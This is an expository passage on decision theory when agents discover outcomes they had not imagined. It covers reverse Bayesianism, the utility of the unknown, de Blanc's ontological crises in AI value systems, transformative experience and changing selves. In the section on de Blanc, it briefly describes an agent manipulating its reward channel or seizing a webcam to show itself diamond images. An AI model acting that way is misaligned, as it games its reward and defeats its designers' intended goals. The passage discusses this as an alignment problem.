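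The agent needs a utility for x, but the usual lottery method doesn't work because nobody can offer x as a sure prize. Suppose a bookmaker promises to pay x if both medicines succeed. Nothing unforeseen has happened in that state, so the bookmaker has nothing to hand over. If the new medicine does have an unforeseen effect, that effect becomes known, and a promise to provide "whatever turned up" has a definite meaning. Karni and Vierø therefore allow a bet to pay x only in states where some act would reveal it.

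Within those states, we can measure the utility of x in nearly the usual way. We could offer a patient two tickets that take effect only if something unforeseen turns up. The first gives her x, whatever it turns out to be. The second gives her a 30 per cent chance of a successful treatment and a 70 per cent chance of a failed one. If success has utility 1, failure has utility 0 and she is indifferent between the tickets, then x has utility 0.3. An additional axiom keeps this number stable by requiring that her ranking of what the tickets give her in the partly described states not depend on what they give her in the fully described ones.

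Karni and Vierø interpret the utility of x as an attitude to the unknown. If two people agree on the utilities of success and failure, the one who assigns x a higher utility is more excited about the unknown, or less afraid of it. This attitude is separate from belief. Someone who thinks an unforeseen effect is very unlikely can still dread it, and would then assign x a low probability and a very low utility.

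For example, suppose the established medicine succeeds with probability 0.6 and fails with probability 0.4. It has been in use for so long that the patient sees no chance of a surprise. She thinks the new medicine will succeed with probability 0.65, fail with probability 0.25 and have an unforeseen effect with probability 0.1. The two are worth

u(established) = 0.6 and u(new) = 0.65 + 0.1 × u(x).

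She should take the new medicine if u(x) is greater than −0.5. The new medicine is worth 0.65 if u(x) = 0, and 0.45 if u(x) = −2. The first model does not include x. If the medicines' outcomes are independent and we redistribute the missing 0.1 of probability proportionally, the new medicine's chance of success becomes 0.65/0.9, or about 0.72, and both patients should take it.

Such choices can show whether someone suspects the list is incomplete. A patient might prefer to bet on the new medicine's success but take the established one. If success and failure were the only outcomes she had in mind, taking a medicine would amount to betting on its success, so these two choices would conflict. They make sense if she fears an effect the bets don't cover.

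Karni and Vierø suggest that the same device can represent ordinary oversight. For example, someone planning a journey may list the possible delays and worry that they have left out a familiar one.

x gives the hunter-gatherer a reason to accept or refuse a first lesson, because he can ask how he feels about a visit that may lead to something he has never thought of. His answer will be crude, because the model assigns a single utility to everything unknown. Acts can differ in how likely they are to lead to x but not in how good x would be, so an unimagined disease and an unimagined kind of understanding have the same utility until he discovers one of them. Simon Grant and John Quiggin's model separates good surprises from bad ones by having two unforeseen outcomes, one better than everything known and one worse. This makes every surprise extreme, whereas Karni and Vierø let x fall anywhere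 on the scale.

### After a discovery, how much is still unknown

When the agent becomes able to describe part of what was unknown, it has to decide how much is still unknown. Karni and Vierø contrast the mapping of the Earth, which left fewer and fewer regions to find, with the discoveries of atoms and the structure of DNA, which raised questions that nobody could have asked before.

Suppose the patient learns that the new medicine can destroy the sense of smell, and gives this a probability of 0.04. She had previously set aside 0.1 for the unknown. If she now thinks 0.06 is enough for the unknown, success and failure can keep their probabilities of 0.65 and 0.25. If she still thinks the unknown deserves 0.1, the 0.04 has to come from success and failure, which fall proportionally, to about 0.62 and 0.24. If the discovery makes her less confident and she raises the unknown to 0.2, they fall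 further, to about 0.55 and 0.21. In all three cases success remains 2.6 times as likely as failure, as the theorem requires.

The theorem about these revisions doesn't cover the utility of x, so it doesn't connect that utility with the value of what the agent finds. The hunter-gatherer could assign −2 to the unknown and later assign 4 to category theory. He may also become less afraid of further discoveries, but the theorem doesn't require it.

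If similar discoveries happen again and again, past experience can guide the estimate of how much is still unknown. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, shows which preferences correspond to rules that statisticians use for predicting new species. Suppose a forager has found T fruits of k different kinds, including nⱼ of kind j. The probabilities for the next find are

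P(a new kind) = (αk + θ) / (T + θ),
P(known kind j) = (nⱼ − α) / (T + θ).

A larger θ means that the forager expected more novelty from the start, and a larger α means that past novelties raise the expectation of new ones more. Augustus De Morgan's rule of 1838, probably the oldest of its kind, sets α = 0 and θ = 1. After ten fruits, six of one kind, three of another and one of a third, the rule gives a new kind a probability of 1/11, or about 9 per cent. With α = 0.5, the probability would be 2.5/11, or about 23 per cent.

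If the eleventh fruit is new, De Morgan's rule changes the probabilities of the first two kinds from 6/11 and 3/11 to 6/12 and 3/12. The first is still twice as likely as the second, so the rule satisfies reverse Bayesianism. Schipper proves that the general rule does too, but some other ways of predicting novelty that seem reasonable don't. None of these formulas helps the forager decide whether a new fruit is worth eating.

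### Experiments

*Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025) tests how people revise their beliefs after an event they had not foreseen. The researchers' summary of this work, *Revising Beliefs in Light of the Unforeseen*, reports no systematic deviation from reverse Bayesianism when the new situation contained elements of the old one. But if a change of regime was possible, participants eventually gave up their model of the old world for a completely different view.

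An earlier version of the study, also titled *Reverse Bayesianism* (2020), reports two pre-registered experiments. When an event was reasonably unforeseeable, participants did not seem to expect anything unknown. In this respect they were more like the agent in Karni and Vierø's first model than the agent who sets aside some probability for "none of the above".

These results give the belief rule limited support. A lack of systematic deviation is weaker evidence than a close match for each person, because individual errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The experiments are also about probabilities, so they don't establish whether people keep the same utilities for old outcomes or how they value new ones.

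Two other experiments come closer to testing utilities because they deal with attitudes to risk. According to Karni and Vierø, Ma and Schipper (2016) tested the axiom of invariant risk preferences and could not reject it, while Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov (2016) found that people's risk preferences did change after exposure to a situation whose possible states they didn't fully know. Ma and Schipper suspect that participants in the other experiment thought there might be still more they hadn't been told. If so, their attitude to the unknown may have changed while the utilities of the known outcomes stayed the same. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from a team whose own result conflicts with the one being explained. The evidence on whether old utilities stay fixed will remain mixed until someone separates the two effects.

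### Objections to the belief rule

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2021) argue that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality, because becoming aware of a new possibility can be relevant to the relative likelihood of old ones. Suppose a teacher receives two nearly identical essays. She is 90 per cent sure that one student copied from the other and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they worked separately. Then it occurs to her that both may have followed the same template. That would be a way of working separately, so she should raise the odds of separate work relative to copying, even though she hasn't ruled anything out.

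One reply is to apply the rule to the beliefs she held before she saw the essays. Suppose she then put copying at 0.1 and separate work at 0.9, and thought near-identical essays 90 per cent likely if one student had copied but only about 1.1 per cent likely if they had worked separately. Multiplying gives 0.09 for copying and 0.01 for separate work, which matches the nine-to-one odds on copying she originally reached after reading the essays. Now suppose a tenth of separate work involves a shared template, which would also make near-identical essays 90 per cent likely. The figure for separate work becomes 0.09 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.011, or about 0.09, so the odds are even. The new idea makes near-identical essays more likely under separate work, while the odds on copying from before she read them stay at one to nine. The reply works if she can remember or reconstruct what she believed before reading,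 which people often can't.

Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* (2021) builds a similar separation into a general rule called extended Bayesianism. The agent first spreads its old probabilities over the new distinctions and then conditions on what it has learned. In Piermont's example, a patient's symptoms indicate disease A with probability ½ and B and C with probability ¼ each. The doctor says researchers have split C into two variants, and that the tests rule out the second. If the patient divides C's probability equally between the variants, he removes the second variant's ⅛ and divides the remaining probabilities by ⅞, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

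A is still twice as likely as B, because the news did not rule out any part of either. But B was as likely as C and is now twice as likely. Piermont's rule allows such a shift only when the agent has ruled out part of the possibility that becomes relatively less likely. If the news rules out part of every old possibility, the rule hardly restricts the new beliefs. Piermont compares this case to a paradigm shift, and the rule would also permit the participants in Becker and colleagues' experiments to overhaul their views.

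Karni and colleagues make a more limited change to the original theory. Their example is the Michelson–Morley experiment, which did not find the differences in the speed of light that the ether theory predicted. This result added an outcome physicists had not considered and ruled out states they had thought possible. In the revised theorem, only the old states that are still possible have to keep their relative probabilities, and the new utility function still extends the old one.

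Anna Mahtani (2021) raises a problem about descriptions. Suppose you hear singing in the shower of a flat that, as far as you know, has only two residents, the landlord and one tenant, Bob. You think each is equally likely to be the singer. It then occurs to you that there may be a second tenant, and you give a probability of 0.2 to this person being the singer. If you keep the odds between Bob and the landlord even, each gets 0.4. But then "a tenant is singing" has a probability of 0.6 and "the landlord is singing" has 0.4, although you used to think these equally likely, so you can't preserve both comparisons.

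A defender can answer that the rule applies to the old states, and that the old state was the one in which Bob sings. This settles the arithmetic, but you still have to decide which description picks out the old state. Utilities require the same decision. Once there are phonographs, the listener who valued an evening of music at 10 has to decide whether the 10 belongs to music in general or to live music. The listener can extend the old function straightforwardly only after matching the old outcome with one of the new ones.

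The objections about evidence, by contrast, barely weaken the claim about utilities. The teacher can change her mind about who copied without changing how bad she thinks copying is. In the original theory, the axiom of invariant risk preferences alone is enough to carry the old utilities over, and it involves only lotteries with stated probabilities. Someone who rejects awareness consistency can therefore keep invariant risk preferences, even though that axiom is redundant for those who accept both. Karni and Vierø also show that the belief rule doesn't depend on expected utility, since it holds for agents who have definite probabilities but evaluate lotteries in some other way.

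### Recent uses and extensions

Economists have begun to use the belief rule in models of bargaining and contracts. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, study a buyer, such as a homeowner hiring a builder, who can't conceive of all the costs the builder might have. The builder can tell her about other possible costs before she offers him a choice of contracts. She then keeps the relative odds of the cost levels she already had in mind, except for any that his decision to speak rules out.

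If the homeowner has overlooked only high costs, every builder with such costs has a reason to mention them, because otherwise none of her contracts would suit him. If she has overlooked only low costs, no builder tells her, since she would then expect a cheaper job. A builder's disclosure therefore gives her evidence about him as well as a new idea, so Francetich and Schipper apply reverse Bayesianism only to the possibilities that this evidence doesn't rule out.

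All these models assume that the agent's new picture of the world contains the old one. *Do You Know What I Mean?* (Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin, 2026) drops this assumption. It considers two people, or one person at two times, whose languages divide the world differently. For example, one language describes the price of oil in steps of 10 dollars and the other in steps of 100 yuan, worth 15 dollars. "Between 500 and 700 yuan" means between 75 and 105 dollars, which the first language can't express. The closest statements are "between 80 and 100 dollars", which is too narrow, and "between 70 and 110 dollars", which is too wide.

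Translating between such languages turns one probability into a range, with the narrow statement giving the lower limit and the wide one the upper. A similar problem would arise for utilities, because the agent can't simply carry over an old outcome's utility if the new language has no exact counterpart for that outcome.

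## When a discovery changes the old values

A patient who hears of an unforeseen side effect can keep her old utilities, because she still values a cure as much as before. Other discoveries only seem to change old values. For example, a homeowner may stop caring about candles once she has electric light. Suppose she always values an evening at √L, where L is the amount of light in the room. A candle gives 1 unit and an electric lamp gives 99. A candle adds √1 − √0 = 1 to the value of the evening in a dark room, but only √100 − √99, or about 0.05, when the lamp is on.

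The candle now adds 95 per cent less, but the owner's utility function hasn't changed. Candles and lamps are substitutes, so they interact negatively, like the pickle and the ice cream. The function still ranks two candles above one in a room without a lamp. If she goes straight back to looking for candles in a power cut, that would confirm that electric light changed her circumstances and not her values.

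The old utilities are harder to keep if the discovery shows that the agent's description of the world was wrong, or if a new experience changes what the agent wants.

### A goal stated in atoms

The forager who valued the river spirit's favour ended up with a term in her utility function that referred to nothing. An ontology here is the set of states and entities an agent uses to describe its world, and an ontological crisis occurs when the agent replaces its ontology while its goals are still stated in the old one. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses their religious faith. Their goals may suddenly stop making sense, and they have to rebuild their preferences around a new view of the world.

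*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) explains how artificial agents can face the same problem. Programmers who write a utility function by hand need an ontology they understand, but a powerful agent will later improve or replace that ontology. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers state this goal in terms of the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, and its new ontology may not include them at all. The agent can still predict what will happen in the region, but its utility function can't evaluate those predictions.

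One way to avoid the problem is to define utility over the agent's sensory inputs, which keep the same form when its theories change. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, does this by maximizing the numbers that arrive through a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and the agent may try to manipulate the channel. LessWrong's *Ontology identification* describes an agent that is supposed to make diamonds but whose utility function rewards webcam images of them. The agent could take control of the webcam and show itself those images.

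### Translating the old utility function

De Blanc proposes translating the utility function into the new ontology. He works with models that have a finite number of states, which the agent doesn't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a state with some probability, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the state.

Write U₀ for the agent's utility function on the old states. De Blanc looks for a map φ that translates each new state into old ones. A new state may have no exact counterpart, so φ assigns it a probability for each old state. The utility of a new state s is then

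U₁(s) = the sum of φ(o given s) × U₀(o) over all old states o.

The map runs from new states to old ones because only the old states have utilities to look up.

De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labeled. If the structures are identical, the map should pair each state with its counterpart. If they are nearly identical, it should come close to doing so. He expects the models to be similar because both describe the same reality.

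He also uses a second map, from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse. With both maps, each model can simulate the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, the agent can translate its present state into the old model, work out the result there, and translate the result back. This should match the new model's prediction as closely as possible, and the reverse procedure should do the same for the old model's predictions. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

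To measure how close two predictions are, de Blanc uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p gives the true probabilities and q approximates them,

D(p ‖ q) = the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible results.

This is zero when q matches p exactly, and infinite when q rules out something that p allows. Let the matrix Tˣ contain the probabilities of moving between states after action x, and let A contain the probabilities of the sensor readings in each state, with subscripts 0 and 1 for the old and new models. Applied to matrices, D adds up the divergences of their columns. The best pair of maps minimizes

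the sum of [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] over all actions x, plus D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the last two terms, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. The version above follows his explanation in words.)

### The corridor with a fifth place

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, but it stays where it is if it tries to go past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the right end has a utility of 1 and the other places have a utility of 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places.

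A computer search started from random maps and kept making small improvements. De Blanc ran it ten times, and the best result was this:

| New place, from the left | Old place it translates to | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, each with a probability of about ½ | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 (the right end) | 1 |

The agent should therefore go to the right end of the longer corridor, which is what most people would expect.

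The translation is less accurate in the middle. Suppose the agent is at the new third place and moves right, which takes it to the fourth. In the old model, the simulated agent starts at the old second or third place and moves to the old third or fourth. Translating back gives the correct place, the new fourth, a probability of only about 0.36, with about 0.14 on the third and 0.50 on the fifth. This does no harm here, since all the middle places are worth 0. But if the agent's goal had been to stand at the old second place, the new third place would be worth about 0.5. That value would come from how well the two models fit together and might have nothing to do with how much the agent would like standing there.

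De Blanc writes that, "stretching plausibility a bit", the agent might stop one step short of the right end because the corridor is longer than it thought. Whether that is strange depends on why it wanted to stand at the old fourth place. An agent that wants to use a door at the right end should go to the fifth place, but one that wants to be exactly three steps from a heater at the left end should go to the fourth. The matrices don't represent doors or heaters, so the method gives both agents the same translation.

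De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only finite models with fixed sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large ontologies. He leaves open what to do when sensors or actions change, when the models use time steps of different lengths, or when states vary continuously. He also suggests that the agent might need only one model, utilities for some of its states, and a way to generalize from those to the rest.

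In the comments on *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a forum post about the paper (jimrandomh, 2011), one commenter thought it premature to look for algorithms while so many philosophical questions about ontologies were open. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can change when the two distributions are swapped. This asymmetry is probably harmless, since de Blanc always treats a model's own predictions as the true ones and adds up the translation errors in both directions. But he gives no reason for preferring this measure to others, and a different one could produce different numbers for the middle of the corridor.

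### No new state can beat the best old one

The method has another limit, which de Blanc doesn't discuss. U₁(s) is an average of old utilities, with weights that are never negative and that add up to 1. An average can't be greater than the largest number in it or less than the smallest, so

the lowest old utility ≤ U₁(s) ≤ the highest old utility.

However strange the new ontology is, no state in it can be better than the best old state or worse than the worst.

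This rules out some reasonable preferences. The listener who valued music at 12 and the presence of players at −2 gave a concert 10 and silence 0. If those were the best and worst old states, a translation can't assign more than 10 to recorded music, although this listener would value it at 12. Similarly, if a feast at 1 was the best evening the hunter-gatherer knew, no translation could assign category theory the 4 that the lottery method found for him. Translation works for new descriptions of things the agent already valued, but the agent has to make a new judgement about a good that is itself new.

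A poor translation also narrows the range of utilities, because it averages good states with bad ones. De Blanc expects a practical agent to divide its probability among several ontologies, and the narrowing then affects its choices. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 in the old ontology but, after a blurred translation, only from 0.4 to 0.6 in the new one. Suppose also that an act would take the agent from the worst state to the best if the old ontology is true, and from the best to the worst if the new one is. Even if the agent is 80 per cent sure of the new ontology, the act has an expected gain of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the agent performs it. The agent therefore gives too much weight to an ontology it thinks is probably false, because utilities have a wider range there.

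### Keeping one ontology for everything

An agent can avoid translation by using one ontology for both its beliefs and its utility function and never replacing it. *Ontology identification* works through an extreme case, in which an agent with unlimited computing power wants as much diamond as possible. Its programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They define diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and they let the agent consider only universes made of classical atoms.

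When this agent sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments, it can't conclude that atoms have parts. The simplest explanation it can find is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the agent sees. Its utility function still works, but the agent now tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe it imagines outside the computer. Nobody knows what it would do as a result.

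LessWrong compares this agent with one that believes in quarks but assigns the same utility to every universe that contains them. The two would behave identically, so an agent that never translates its values cares only about worlds that fit its original ontology, even though its programmers wanted diamonds in the actual universe.

Common sense would tell the agent that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons. The agent must then decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and forms the same chemical bonds, counts as carbon. If it does, the agent should choose 120 grams of carbon-14 diamond over 100 grams of ordinary diamond; otherwise, it should choose the ordinary diamond. Its old utility function can't settle the question because it never distinguished the two, and more physics won't settle it either. LessWrong compares this with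 deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the mental abilities of the people we are used to valuing. In both cases, choosing how to translate the old value means deciding what to value.

A realistic agent would probably face such decisions long before it discovered any new physics. It might think about aeroplanes in terms of wings and about chemistry in terms of atoms, and it could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds at any time. Defining utility over propositions, as Demski does, doesn't help unless the agent also has a rule for carrying a value from an old concept to a new one.

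### When something valuable turns out to have parts

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes such a rule. If something you value turns out to consist of something else, you should by default value the second thing as you valued the first. For example, people who value warmth for its own sake might learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Hot water is still as hot as ever, so they need not despair that the universe contains no real heat. Under the rule, they go on preferring a warm summer to a cold winter.

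Sometimes the rule is not enough on its own. If these people had valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing, they would learn from science that the two are unrelated phenomena. They might then value both, or the difference might lead them to stop valuing one.

Arbital presents the rule as a norm and doesn't claim that logic requires it. Someone who has just learned about particles could resolve the confusion by valuing the particles' motion or by ceasing to care about warmth. Either choice is consistent, and the person would be content with the resulting values. The argument for keeping the old value is that people who are still undecided would probably not want to end up caring about nothing.

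This default works well for heat because moving particles do everything heat was supposed to do. The river spirit has no such replacement, because melting snow can't favour anyone, so the forager still has to make a new judgement.

*Extension & Universality* (2015) suggests a stricter test, which its author admits is not yet precise. An agent should accept a change of ontology only if the new choices, projected back onto the old ontology, are the ones the old goals would have recommended. A statistician who adds a variable to a model passes this test if the errors get smaller by the original measure. The corridor example also passes, since the agent still walks to the right end. But a test this strict can also preserve the mistakes behind the old goals. Applied literally, it would require the forager to keep making offerings, because in her old ontology stopping would offend the spirit.

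### Experiences that change the person

The forager's beliefs were wrong, but even a person with a perfectly accurate description of the world can be unable to keep the old numbers. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences can't be valued in advance and may change the values a person would use to judge them. Paul (2019) illustrates this with the choice to become a vampire. Friends who have become vampires recommend it, but they say you can't know what it is like until you are one.

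Her main real-life example is becoming a parent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* sets out the argument. To choose by expected utility, you need a utility for each outcome. The utility of being a parent depends largely on what it is like, which you can learn only by becoming one, so you have no reliable number to put into the calculation. Parenthood may also change your deepest preferences, and then you don't know whether to use your present utilities or your later ones.

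Several philosophers reply that people often know enough to decide reasonably. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience but can't describe it. You can reasonably decide to look, although you have no idea what you will see.

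Paul replies to Harman that a person with enough similar experience may already have gone through the transformation. Against the mystery box, she argues that someone who relies on other people's reports isn't choosing based on what the experience would be like for themselves. She thinks you have to assign the values yourself to make such a personal decision authentically.

The mystery box shows that expected utility needs only a number, which can be an average over possibilities you can't imagine in detail. The hunter-gatherer's 4 for category theory could be such an average. But averaging doesn't solve the problem of changing preferences. If most parents say they are glad they had children, they are judging by tastes that parenthood may have given them. Stigler and Becker could say these parents have become better at enjoying family life, but a childless person still has to decide how much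 that future enjoyment should count.

### Choosing for the sake of discovery

Paul proposes deciding based on whether you want the discovery. A prospective parent would ask whether they want to find out what parenthood is like and who they would become, instead of estimating how much they would enjoy it. This works within the old utility function because someone can value discovery before knowing what they will discover.

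The main difficulty is that many experiences offer discoveries. Having a child, entering a monastery and going blind would all reveal a kind of life you couldn't have known otherwise. If discovery is worth 3 in each case and staying as you are is worth 0, you have a reason to do any of them but no reason to prefer one, much as a taste for novelty wouldn't give the hunter-gatherer a reason to choose category theory over a new board game. Paul could reply that people are more curious about some lives than others, but a person needs some grounds for being more curious about children than about blindness. Those grounds are likely to be things they already know or believe about the two lives, in which case the choice depends mostly on their ordinary values.

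### Weighing past, present and future selves

In a draft of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book published in 2019, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) treats a person as a group of selves who disagree. In one of his examples, Aneri can join the police or become a conservation officer. The police job leaves little room for self-direction, so she would find it frustrating with her present values. But people tend to adopt values that suit their work. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and the job will then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her now.

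Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of the utilities your past, present and future selves assign to an outcome, then calculating expected utility with your present probabilities. Beliefs don't need averaging, because all your selves want true beliefs and your present beliefs already take account of the evidence. Since you may not know how your values will change, he treats your future utility functions as uncertain too.

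Suppose Aneri now assigns 8 to conservation and 4 to the police, but would assign 8.5 to the police after joining. Her values stay the same if she chooses conservation, so that option gets 8. If her present and future selves have equal weight, joining the police gets ½ × 4 + ½ × 8.5 = 6.25. She should join only if her future self gets more than 8/9 of the weight.

A past self can have weight too. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, wanted for years to be a musician, but has lost all interest in that life and now wants to study physics. *Choosing for changing selves I*, a shorter statement of the theory, compares the weights to moral duties, because your decision affects your future selves and your past selves may have made sacrifices that put you where you are.

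The most serious objection is that the rule gives no definite answer until something fixes a common scale for the different selves. Doubling all the numbers for Aneri's future police self leaves that self's preferences unchanged. But the police job is then worth 17 to that self, which raises the job's average to 10.5 and puts it ahead of conservation. Pettigrew proposes a way to match up parts of the selves' scales, but Paul (2022) doubts that we can make such comparisons reliably. She also objects that the rule treats your future selves like other people, when the difficulty was to see how they could be you.

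Pettigrew concedes that his rule can also depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. In his example, someone is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. Not adopting scores 1. Adopting scores 2 if we don't distinguish between an introverted and an extroverted Sophie, and 0 if we do. The 0 seems to be a mistake, because the calculation gives a one-in-three chance to cases in which the parent is certain about Sophie's temperament but wrong. With probabilities that match the parent's beliefs, adopting scores 2 again.

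A simpler version shows that the problem is still real. Suppose living with Sophie will make you fond of whichever temperament she has, before you can tell which it is. You will then assign 6 to being her parent if she has that temperament and −10 if she has the other. If we describe the outcome only as "being Sophie's parent", your future self gives each temperament a probability of ½ and so assigns ½ × 6 + ½ × (−10) = −2. If we specify her temperament, your future self assigns 6 in either case. Your present self assigns 2 in every case. If your present and future selves get equal weight, adopting scores 0 on the coarse description and 4 on the fine one, while not adopting scores 1 on both.

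Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of your past, present or possible future selves cares about. This is sensible if you can foresee what those things are, but the hunter-gatherer can't include the features of a proof that will matter to him after ten years of category theory.

### When the old ranking has to survive

Karni and Vierø's theory assumes that an agent ranks lotteries over old outcomes the same way before and after a discovery. Whether consistency requires this depends on how completely the old outcomes were described and whether the agent's tastes have stayed the same.

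Suppose the old descriptions included everything the agent cares about, the discovery leaves those descriptions correct, and the agent's tastes haven't changed. Then nothing that determines the utility of an old outcome has changed, so the ranking of old outcomes must stay the same. If the hunter-gatherer accepts all this but begins to prefer ordinary evenings to feasts when he learns about category theory, he contradicts himself.

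Losing money through a reversal of preferences is a sign of bad planning only if the agent could have foreseen the reversal. Suppose an agent pays £1 to exchange B for A, then makes a discovery, prefers B and pays £1 to change back. It has lost £2 and gained nothing, but the same could happen to someone who buys a food supplement, learns that it is harmful and pays to exchange it. An agent may suspect that new ideas will change its preferences, but it can't plan around a particular reversal that depends on an idea it doesn't yet have.

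Old descriptions are often incomplete. Suppose a diner values a fish supper at 6 and a meat supper at 5. She then learns of mercury poisoning, which she had never conceived of, and thinks this fish has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm worth −20. The fish supper falls to 6 − 2 = 4, below the meat. She is still consistent, because the 6 was the value of harmless fish, and that hasn't changed. The ranking of outcomes changes if a model lists "fish supper" as an outcome, but if the outcomes are meals together with their effects on health, only the probabilities change.

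A defender of fixed values can always add detail in this way, but too much detail makes the assumption impossible to test. After electric light arrives, an evening by candlelight can be redescribed as an evening by candlelight knowing that better light exists. If we count that as a new outcome, we have to do the same for every other old outcome, because the agent now knows about electric light in all of them. Then no old outcome recurs, so no choice could show that the ranking had changed. The assumption makes predictions only if we decide beforehand which differences between outcomes count.

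When an agent replaces its ontology, consistency requires even less. People who learn what heat consists of may keep their ranking of summers and winters, and Arbital's default is a good reason to do so. But they could also stop caring about warmth without contradicting themselves. The forager can't straightforwardly keep her old ranking, since she no longer believes in the spirit.

If an experience changes the agent's tastes, holding the old values fixed is a simplification. It works well for a patient who reads about a side effect, but poorly for someone about to become a parent. For the hunter-gatherer, it probably gets worse with time. After one lesson, he is likely to rank feasts and ordinary evenings as he always did. After ten years, an observer could offer him the old lotteries again. If he now turns down a feast, he may have lost his taste for feasts, or he may want to finish a proof.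 The observer can find out which by asking again on an evening when he has no proof to finish.
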